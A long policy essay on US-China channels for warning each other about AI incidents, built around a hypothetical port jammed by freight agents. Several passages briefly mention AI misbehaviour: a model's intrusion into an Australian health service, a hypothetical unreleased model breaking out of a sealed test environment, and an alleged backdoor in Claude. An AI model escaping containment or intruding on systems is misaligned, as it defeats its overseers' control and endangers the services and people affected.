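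Perry World House suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear matters may be easier to reach than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons separately. If so, the United States and China could begin with an AI version of Article 3 covering any unexplained AI activity in missile warning or nuclear command networks. Both governments own and closely monitor those networks, so neither would have to wait for a company to report an incident. The danger also resembles the one that worried negotiators in 1971. Al-Sayed notes that nuclear command systems are entangled with other military systems, and that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. A duty limited to these networks would be the easiest to draft, but it would not cover the jammed port.

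## A civilian technical channel inside a standing dialogue

The jammed port is a civilian failure, so the people best able to explain it are engineers and the officials who deal with AI companies. Few of them work with a leaders' hotline. In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published two designs that would connect such people directly. In July, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, recommended a dedicated line between civilian agencies for urgent AI warnings. Two months later, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposed making such warnings one task of a regular dialogue.

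### A narrow channel in regular use

Elmgren and Koh find four faults in the existing lines: the lines are slow, the people on them don't understand AI, the two governments have no agreed procedure for an AI incident, and Beijing has let calls go unanswered when relations were bad. Slowness alone would rule out the military telephone link in the port case, because a call on it takes 48 hours' notice and the defence minister has one hour. This also counts against Ruhl's cheaper option of discussing AI incidents on existing lines.

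The new channel would link only the United States and China, which lead in advanced AI, because other members would bring their own agendas. It would carry technical facts about incidents, and neither government would have to use it. Civilian agencies would run it, since political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. Staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the line would work when needed.

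Voluntary use answers an objection from people who distrust any agreement with Beijing. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, warns that when cheating is hard to detect, an agreement constrains the party that honours it and gives the other an edge. Neither side can cheat in this way if neither has promised anything. The drawback is that governments would probably explain fewer accidents than under Ruhl's duty to report.

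American officials might also fear that China would demand concessions for taking part. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal danger, because neither would then hold up a channel it wanted for itself. Elmgren and Koh see some signs of this. Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with a limited release, seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk, and it worried Chinese specialists too. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

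The September agreement, reached in talks that excluded chips, fits their argument. But agreeing to set up a link is easy. A harder test will come when one government has to admit a failure while its companies face restrictions from the other.

### What the channel would leave out

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property so seriously that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. This definition deliberately excludes a model whose answers slowly get worse. It would probably also exclude the OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian health service, which does not seem to have needed a large-scale response. Near misses can count, because an event can endanger property without destroying any.

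A jammed port would meet the urgency test once hospitals ran short of medicines or food began to rot. But the definition refers to a single AI system, so an official would have to treat thousands of freight agents as one system before calling its behaviour unexpected.

The channel would handle dangers that both governments share, such as loss of control, accidental effects across borders and the theft of a model by criminals. Other channels would handle exchanges of intelligence, disputes about who was responsible, and clearly hostile acts that a government has attributed to a state.

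The channel is easier to use if its messages don't address who is responsible. An engineer in the rival country can report, without consulting a lawyer or exposing a source, that the requests come from booking agents that retry every four seconds. A senior official would have to approve a statement that the government is not responsible. The engineer's report is also more useful to the defence minister, whose own staff can check it against the logs.

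The exclusion of attacks is harder to apply, because in the first hour nobody knows whether the outage is an attack. Suppose the minister's advisers decide after forty minutes that the rival probably ordered it. They might hand the matter to military and intelligence officials and stop reading the engineers' messages, including one that would have shown they were wrong. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing that technical staff will keep talking whomever either side blames.

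A three-tier framework would determine when officials use the channel and how it works at each tier. Elmgren and Koh draw on the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), which distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, describes information sharing as continuous and based on relationships. Reporting begins when an event meets set criteria, and is usually legally required. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" because their version is voluntary.

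If the tiers follow those distinctions, information sharing in the port case might be a note in March that certain payment agents retry too often. Notification would be a message to the other government in June that the agents were now doing this at a port. The response would include the calls in which engineers agreed when to shut the agents off. The March note might be the most valuable of the three, because it could prevent the jam.

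### From a channel to a dialogue

The September proposal is larger. Godek and Elmgren want an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- establishing procedures for notification
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

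Each government would appoint a representative to lead its side. A coordinating group would work with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce the structure in phases.

Phases are sensible, but the early ones could last a long time. Officials can compare definitions without admitting anything, so they may not hurry to move on to warnings. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than five years when they defined nine risk terms in Munich. It would be safer for governments to agree on two phone numbers and a simple form at the first meeting of their dialogue and improve the definitions afterwards.

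The joint reviews could make later warnings easier to believe. If they had traced nine of the last ten large outages to accidents and one to an attack, a minister facing the next outage would have some reason to start by assuming a 10 per cent chance of an attack, even in a tense week. The minister would then be less likely to take suspicious logs as proof of one.

The July proposal keeps the channel civilian, whereas AIRID would have both military and civilian subgroups. Under AIRID, the governments would also adapt existing defence talks and the military telephone link to deal with AI in the physical world. This makes sense for a stray drone, which a navy understands better than a cyber regulator does. But it also means that Godek and Elmgren take their main precedent from the kind of institution that the July proposal describes as especially easy to disrupt.

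### The maritime agreement of 1998

That precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which US Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed in Beijing on 19 January 1998. In this *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), the US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense agreed to meet, but they set no rules for ships and accepted no duty to warn each other.

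Delegations led by an admiral or general meet once a year for two or three days, alternating between the two countries. Both sides have to accept every item on the agenda. The text suggests practical ones, such as search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the navigation rules. Working groups of specialists study particular questions and report to the annual meeting, and the two sides can arrange special meetings about specific concerns. The heads of delegation sign a summary in English and Chinese. Either side may release the summary, but both keep the details private.

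Several of these terms help explain why the agreement has lasted more than 25 years. It has no expiry date, so nobody has to defend renewing it when relations are bad. (Elmgren and Koh want renewal provisions in their channel, which would give its opponents a set occasion to try to end it.) A government can protest by giving written notice that it will miss a meeting, which is much less drastic than ending the agreement on three months' notice. The agreement also requires so little of either side that leaving would save almost nothing.

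The meetings have often been more than a year apart. The third took place in April 2002, more than four years after the signing and a year after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Office of International Information Programs (2002), a US government press service, described the atmosphere as "professional and cooperative". According to the South China Morning Post, the framework was suspended from 2022, when Beijing cut a series of contacts over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Officers from both sides later met again, including in the Chinese port of Qingdao.

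Godek and Elmgren conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. The record supports this if "sustain" allows for long breaks. But political crises caused those breaks, and warnings matter most in a crisis. A message about the port cannot wait for relations to improve the way a review of last year's incidents can. The maritime agreement is therefore a good model for AIRID's definitions, information sharing and reviews, but a poor one for notification. A warning line would need a separate promise that staff will answer it even while their governments are cancelling meetings.

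It is also doubtful how much the talks have improved safety at sea. The U.S. Navy presents them as a way to make incidents less likely, but Steven Stashwick observed in The Diplomat, after a round of Military Maritime Consultative Agreement talks in Hawaii, that unsafe encounters persisted. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* lists aggressive Chinese confrontations at sea and in the air among the things that have damaged relations between the two militaries. Nobody can say how many more incidents there would have been without the talks.

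One reason for the modest results is the agreement's wording. Both sides agreed to discuss operations carried out "in accordance with international law", but they still disagree about what that law permits off China's coast. *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*, a page on the law of the sea from UNCLOS Debate, describes the agreement as an American attempt to settle this dispute. Officials could repeat the mistake by agreeing to report "AI incidents" without agreeing on what counts as one.

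### A reporting form and some Chinese conditions

A short policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, recommends that the two governments report through secure national contact points within 48 hours of any incident above a numerical threshold, such as a disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour. The report would describe the model, the type of failure, the damage, the follow-up and whether the problem was contained. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, with no penalties for what a report revealed.

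The form is useful, and 48 hours is a reasonable time to learn from an accident, but the deadline is too long for the memo's main aim, which is to prevent escalation. A government could comply by sending its report 47 hours after the port jammed, almost two days after the minister briefed the cabinet. To calm a crisis as well, the sender would have to provide a few lines within minutes, marking what it did not yet know, and complete the form later.

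The memo would also let a working group of developers from both countries review the reports. The developers would understand the failures better than most officials, but they would be reading about their competitors' weaknesses. Companies that expected this might put as little as possible in writing.

Chinese scholars have proposed similar mechanisms, with conditions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises three from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. The first is reciprocity. Both sides should exchange incident reports and testing methods, but China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. The second is that the talks stick to high-risk subjects, so that security does not become a pretext for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The third is openness to other countries,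 especially developing ones.

The IAPS channel meets the first two conditions fairly well, because it is narrow and voluntary. It conflicts with the third, although Elmgren and Koh would allow more members later. Reciprocity could still be a problem. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the centre where Cai is deputy director, quotes Bessent as wanting to put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who read that might suspect that an American notification form was a first step toward American rules.

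In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests starting smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who could later become part of a formal crisis mechanism, and a joint technical group that meets regularly. Her list of things to communicate is broader than the IAPS definition and includes unexpected behaviour by advanced models, whether or not it endangers anyone, and large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure. The port outage would count as such a failure whether or not the agents formed one system.

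Xiao also includes notices of AI vulnerabilities, which could supply the routine traffic that an AI channel would otherwise lack. A small poll offers some evidence that officials could make this work. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports polling seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six participants in unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only two of twelve topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The respondents came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the more pessimistic ones had more experience negotiating with Beijing.

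Vulnerabilities can also cause quarrels. Xiao recalls that China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A private notice to Washington might have let Anthropic explain or fix the problem before the accusation became public. American intelligence agencies would also have learned from it what Chinese researchers could find.

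### Who would answer

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. A State Department director could have a deputy from CAISI, much as the director of the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has a military deputy. On the Chinese end, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and online content, or the CAC might lead. The policy memo would instead pair CAISI, which appears there under its former name, with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research institutions.

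Each IAPS pair joins an office that can speak for its government with one that has some knowledge of AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains why one office would not be enough. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test advanced models have little power and the powerful agencies cannot test them. No agency in either country combines knowledge of models, authority over security and a diplomatic mandate. The table applies this account to a warning channel.

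| Possible host | What it would bring | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Skill in testing models, and voluntary agreements with leading American developers | Power over companies, and secure political backing |
| State Department | Diplomats and experience of arms control | Its own capacity to test models |
| US Treasury | A secretary close to the president, and existing talks with Beijing | A large staff for AI, and a traditional role in the field |
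| CAC | Authority over Chinese AI services, and a short route to top leaders | A body that specialises in the risks of the most advanced models |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | A mandate for international talks on AI | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other agencies |
| CnAISDA | Links to Chinese AI laboratories and safety researchers | Official authority, and a testing operation of its own |

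CAISI's position is insecure, which is a problem because a Chinese duty officer needs a stable American counterpart. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. Another problem is that CAISI knows the companies that build models, but the freight agents belong to logistics firms. Its engineers would have to ask a developer which customers were running the agents, and if those customers were using a downloaded model, the developer might not know.

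Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that the CAC reports to, so the Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the leadership quickly. But the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, so American officials might hesitate to send the agency details of a software weakness.

These problems are less serious for a warning channel than for the wider dialogue. The Asia Society's analysts focus largely on how governments could agree on testing and releasing models, and they expect that process to take at least one to two years. A warning needs only one person on each side who understands the logs and another who has permission to speak. Xiao's emergency contacts could begin on that basis. But the gap between expertise and authority would return once somebody had to act, because neither a diplomat nor a CAISI engineer can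 order a freight company to switch off its agents.

The analysts also argue that the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it on the American side. The R Street Institute similarly complains that the Chinese delegation lacked technical people. This lack of expertise was probably a secondary cause. Engineers would have argued just as bitterly over chips, and a new administration that wanted the talks could have appointed better-qualified delegates.

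### What Treasury leadership means

Neither of the American agencies that IAPS prefers currently runs the talks. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This supports the guess that they counted the New York conversation as the first exchange. Personnel changes partly explain the arrangement. Fudan University notes that David Sacks left as White House AI adviser in March and that the trade teams were already discussing AI before the May summit.

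Putting the Treasury in charge has advantages. Bessent has easy access to Trump and regularly meets a senior counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng; the September consultations were the eighth round. Both governments want things from the trade talks, so they may be slower to cancel them than military meetings. Treasury officials also understand banks and payments, which would help with one half of the port crisis.

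The main disadvantage is that the same people bargain over tariffs, chips and AI warnings, so either side can withhold cooperation on one to gain something on another. Kimmel wanted export controls to stay in economic channels, apart from talks on AI safety. The AI talks now take place in an economic channel too, so they are much less separate from export controls.

On 16 November, two days before Trump landed for the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The chip restrictions were the kind of step she had in mind, though there is no evidence that they delayed the November AI exchange.

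After the summit Bessent discussed chip licences, trade and military AI in a television interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. As he describes it, the promise goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the promise. But a tariff truce still awaits Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. If that meeting goes badly, the officials responsible for the truce will also decide how quickly to build the AI channel.

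Treasury could negotiate the channel and let other agencies run it. The 1998 agreement is a useful model because two ministries signed it and it has long outlasted the ministers then in office. A similar agreement between the State Department and the Foreign Ministry, with CAISI and the CAC as technical contacts, would give the channel permanent staff whose work did not depend on a trade deal. Bessent might not want to give up the channel, and several other American agencies would like a larger role in AI. Beijing would also have to choose between the Commerce Ministry, which speaks for the consultations where the AI talks began, and the Foreign Ministry, which published the channel's terms.

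## Alternatives: exchange of practice, binding limits or a multilateral system

Even a well-staffed channel would only carry news of failures that had already begun. Some critics think the United States and China aren't ready for such a channel and should start by comparing how they test AI. Others would rather limit the AI systems themselves or bring in more governments.

### A modest exchange of practice

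Two months before the governments agreed on the channel, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued for a smaller step, in which technical experts from both governments would meet regularly and tell each other how they test AI models before release and how they keep them under control. They would start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would give anything up in return for the information. Chip exports, Chinese access to the best American models and pressure on China to abandon open-source AI would stay off the agenda.

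Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its own AI safer without waiting for the other to do the same. He thinks enforceable binding agreements are probably impossible for now. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as an example of what is possible. Biden and Xi each already wanted people, rather than AI, to control nuclear weapons, so their officials only had to negotiate when and where to say so.

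They therefore thought that Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, was hoping for too much when he suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. But they would accept a promise to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened, and the bare link agreed in September comes close to that. Their objection applies mainly to the rules that many supporters of a channel want to add.

Knight and Singer (2026) explained in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, how rivals could compare methods without giving away secrets. Developers use red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave. Officials could discuss how to set up such a team, or when to use other AI models in place of human testers, but not which tricks worked. They could also discuss how to safely study in a laboratory whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless substitutes.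 The talks would exclude anything that required access to a model's inner workings. The essay's nuclear precedent is the information that American scientists gave the Soviet Union on preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, rather than inspections or limits on arsenals.

An exchange like this might prevent a port jam. If American engineers described how they test a booking system against thousands of simulated freight agents, Chinese port operators could run the same test and see the retries pile up. But MacCarthy and Schonander's list wouldn't lead anybody to that test, because it covers mistakes by a model, and the freight agents make none. The exchange would do little for the defence minister on the day of a jam, though some of the engineers might already have each other's phone numbers.

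As a more ambitious long-term step, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that auditors test all models for dangerous abilities against a neutral technical body's standards. American cloud companies and websites would have to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. Washington could impose this requirement without a treaty, so it fits the idea of working in parallel. Beijing might see it as a trade barrier, since Chinese developers would need an American certificate to reach American customers.

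### What a warning gives away

Safety advice can also make a rival stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without the right code. The United States wanted the Soviet arsenal to be safer without becoming more effective. RAND urges the same care with AI. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would also make it more useful to an army.

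Knight and Singer's distinction between how testers work and what they find is less helpful for warnings, because the sender has to say what happened. How much this gives away depends on the incident. A rival would learn almost nothing about the state of American or Chinese AI from a message that freight agents are retrying every four seconds. If the message is that an unreleased model has broken out of a sealed test environment, the rival learns that some company has a model able to do so, and an account of how it got out could help others repeat it. The sender could describe the traffic to look for and leave out the method, but the other government would then have less information with which to verify the warning.

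Replies to a notification also reveal information. If Beijing answered that it had already seen the model on three of its networks, Washington would learn something about what Chinese monitors can detect. *MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, reports a Chinese fear that sharing safety data would expose secrets. US Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks. The exchange of practice, though more modest, may be riskier in this respect than a notification channel because it would pass on testing methods at every meeting. A channel would carry technical details only when something had gone wrong, or in whatever routine messages the two sides chose to send.

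Another worry is that China will demand something in return for taking part. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Elmgren and Koh reply that governments which see similar risks have no reason to use a channel as leverage. Suppose, for example, that the channel is worth 10 points to Washington and 2 to Beijing. Beijing loses only 2 by walking away, so it can demand almost any concession that hurts Washington by less than 10. If the channel is worth 10 to each, walking away hurts both equally and Washington can make the same threat.

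This protection is incomplete, because a government that seems more willing to do without the channel can still bluff. People also disagree about whether the two sides' fears are equal. McGuire thinks Beijing worries mainly about falling behind the United States, and much less about criminals or terrorists with powerful AI. Teng, a commentator quoted in China Daily, takes the opposite view, saying that cooperation is "not a concession" but "responsible self-protection."

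### Limits on the systems themselves

MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI development. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, McGuire does want an agreement that constrains both countries, but he thinks Trump should only lay the groundwork for it for now.

He grants that both governments have an interest in stopping the release of a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon. But he argues that as long as Beijing believes it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that would keep it from doing so, and that Washington could not verify such a limit anyway. He adds that Chinese leaders never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within about nine months of that crisis.

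McGuire doesn't want to wait for an AI disaster to have the same effect. He would hold talks only on safety while tightening chip controls, until the American lead in AI grew from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on Chinese AI in exchange for modest limits on American AI. Beijing would also be more likely to comply, since the United States could use its better models to detect cheating.

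McGuire's plan depends on keeping a large American lead, which may already have shrunk. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the gap could be wider. McGuire also does not explain how the two governments should discuss an accident during the years of pressure, when Chinese officials would have most reason to doubt an American warning.

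Triolo, who works at the consultancy DGA Group, objected to a similar argument from Anthropic, writing that publicly blaming China's progress on theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would, unlike McGuire, consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. Washington tightened the controls just before the Shenzhen summit, roughly as McGuire recommends, but the effect on the AI talks is unknown.

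Triolo's red lines would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biological dangers, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by third parties. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS has proposed a looser arrangement of protected infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber acts. If both governments had promised not to interfere with ports and had kept such promises before, a minister facing a jam would have more reason to suspect an accident. But red lines only prohibit deliberate acts, so they would not have prevented the port jam, which was unintended.

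Red lines also lead to disputes over whether they have been breached. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking, and calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. The word "knowingly" alone would let a government deny responsibility for a company it had failed to supervise. Triolo's red line on model theft would face the same difficulty.

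*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would restrict development only when models came close to being able to threaten the whole world. A network of AI safety institutes that included China would judge which models were safe, and other countries would follow the United States and China. *MAD problem* describes a related option, in which inspectors or an umpire like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear sites, would check that both countries ran the same tests.

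The R Street Institute cites two historical warnings about binding limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, but Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934 and built ships without regard to the limits, which other navies had spent years planning around. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ warfare programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would be harder to police than either, since nobody can measure a model's abilities the way an inspector can weigh a ship. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that the IAEA can draw a fairly clear line between a power station and a bomb, but the same AI model can speed up medical research or help kill people.

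The nuclear test talks of 1963 suggest a partial answer to the problem of verifying limits on AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The two governments never agreed on a number, and later that year they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. An AI agreement could likewise begin with what outsiders can see, such as very large data centres.

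A limit on computing power would weaken as methods improved. If developers each year needed only a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability, then after three years a cap set today would allow a model that now needs 27 times that limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects counting and capping altogether, and argues that slowing everyone else down benefits China, which is behind in the most advanced models.

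A channel manages failures without preventing them, as supporters of binding limits rightly point out. But their proposals mostly concern the most powerful models, and the freight agents at the port could run on cheap models that no treaty would cover. Even with limits, states would still need warnings. The 1971 accidents agreement came out of talks on limiting nuclear weapons. R Street opposes binding limits but still favours crisis channels, so the dispute over limits is a poor reason to delay the channel.

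### More governments

A channel between two countries leaves out many of the people who might cause an AI incident or misread one. The freight agents might run on servers in Singapore, where neither Washington nor Beijing could order the data centre to shut them off. If the jammed port were Japanese and Tokyo blamed China, the United States could be drawn in as Japan's ally, but Japan's defence minister would not be able to use the channel.

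In February 2026 governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Of the 85 participating countries, 35 signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Others joined later, and REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The texts from the first two summits received more than 50 and more than 60 endorsements. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

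Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, wrote that Washington wanted to keep its lead in military AI and avoid making rules with China, while Beijing thought the text was vague and feared that it would lock in Western dominance. Jin writes for a Communist Party newspaper, so his account of American motives deserves some caution. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) also reported that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* had noted before the summit that Washington would not drive the discussions as it had at earlier summits.

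The two powers do sign some multilateral texts. Sixteen days after the Spanish summit, both were among 86 countries that signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for trustworthy AI, which contained no concrete commitments, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The Spanish text was not a treaty either, so they probably declined to sign it more because of its military subject than because of the strength of its promises. A worldwide duty to report accidents would be harder for them to accept than either text, at least if it covered military AI.

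Every new member also increases the risk of leaks. If the 45 countries that endorsed the Spanish text shared one warning system, each notice would go to 44 other governments. If each of those had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a software weakness before engineers could fix it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 59 per cent. Members would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and on awkward questions such as whether Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could take part.

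The United States and China disagree about where to base a wider system. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe a dispute over the role of the United Nations, which Beijing favours and the Trump administration distrusts. MacCarthy and Schonander propose letting the bilateral talks grow into a network of specialist officials that would not make rules. Singer (2026) also treats talks between the two powers as a starting point for wider work.

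Starting with two members and adding others later makes sense for warnings, provided the first two plan for the others. The United States and China could each agree to pass a warning on to any government whose ports or servers were involved. The United States could then use what China had told it to answer Japan's question. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain, whose AI Security Institute has technical experts, could help keep talks going when relations between the two powers are bad.

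### Whether safety rules encourage risk

Chinese strategists have a different complaint, mainly about military arrangements. They think rules for close encounters make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, which encourages Washington to send more of them. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, compare this to giving seatbelts to people who drive too fast. Kurt Campbell, a deputy secretary of state under Biden, wrote in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that Beijing sees a code of conduct as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for the Americans.

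The argument is coherent. Suppose American spy planes fly 500 missions a year off China's coast, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. There would be one collision every two years on average. If new rules halved the risk per mission and Washington responded by flying 1,000 missions a year, the collision rate would be the same, and China would face twice as many spy flights.

Campbell replies that the two militaries are now close enough in strength, and encounter each other often enough, for an accident to start a war that neither wants. He thinks Washington should keep pushing for crisis links before an emergency, even if the effort fails. Freeman and McFarland agree that Washington should keep negotiating, but would not count on the results in a crisis.

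Campbell's history also weakens the Chinese argument. American submarines and aircraft operated near China more often after the Cold War, even though Beijing had accepted few rules to make these operations safer, so something other than the rules must have driven the increase. But this doesn't answer Beijing's underlying complaint that the missions take place at all. Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese leaders want to address what they see as the cause of the tension, including American refusal to respect China's "core interests".

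The complaint applies strongly to uncrewed boats. A navy can already take risks with them without endangering a crew, and an agreed signal for lost control would make it even easier to take those risks. A Chinese officer might suspect the US Navy of sending a boat too close on purpose and then reporting a fault. But China also has uncrewed boats and could use the same excuse near the Philippines.

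This objection applies much less to the jammed port. Freight agents are in a rival's port because companies in both countries trade, not because their government wants to show resolve. A warning line might make some of those companies a little careless if they expected officials to clear up after them, but each government could deal with that by fining its own companies. Beijing therefore has less reason to object to a civilian channel than to a military one.

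## Would a warning be answered and believed?

Any channel, civilian or military, is useful only if somebody answers it. The United States and China have had direct lines since 1998, but in most of the known crises since then, China has answered late or not at all. Even an answer may not be enough, because the government that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it.

### Two lines and their rules

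In April 1998, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, as Freeman and McFarland recount. A similar line between China's leaders and Moscow began operating on 3 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, dates the formal agreement on a Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries to February 2008, after years of talks. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, as *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) reports.

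To use this link, one side must first send a written proposal that names the two officials, the reason for the call and a time. If the other side agrees, staff arrange the call. Elmgren and Koh criticise the link for requiring 48 hours' notice, but that rule applies to ordinary calls. The annex on using the link in a crisis, which the USC U.S.-China Institute has published, lets either side ask for a call without notice and lets a substitute take it. But the other side has 24 hours to reply and may refuse, and the whole arrangement is voluntary. The defence minister in the port case has one hour, so Beijing could follow every rule and still answer too late.

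### Calls that went unanswered

American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and killed three journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to phone Jiang Zemin, who would not take the call for several days. On 13 May China's ambassador told the White House that Jiang was ready to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) dates the call to the night of 14 May and records Jiang saying that he had already received Clinton's letter. The two governments therefore communicated first by letter and through an ambassador, the slow methods that hotlines are meant to avoid.

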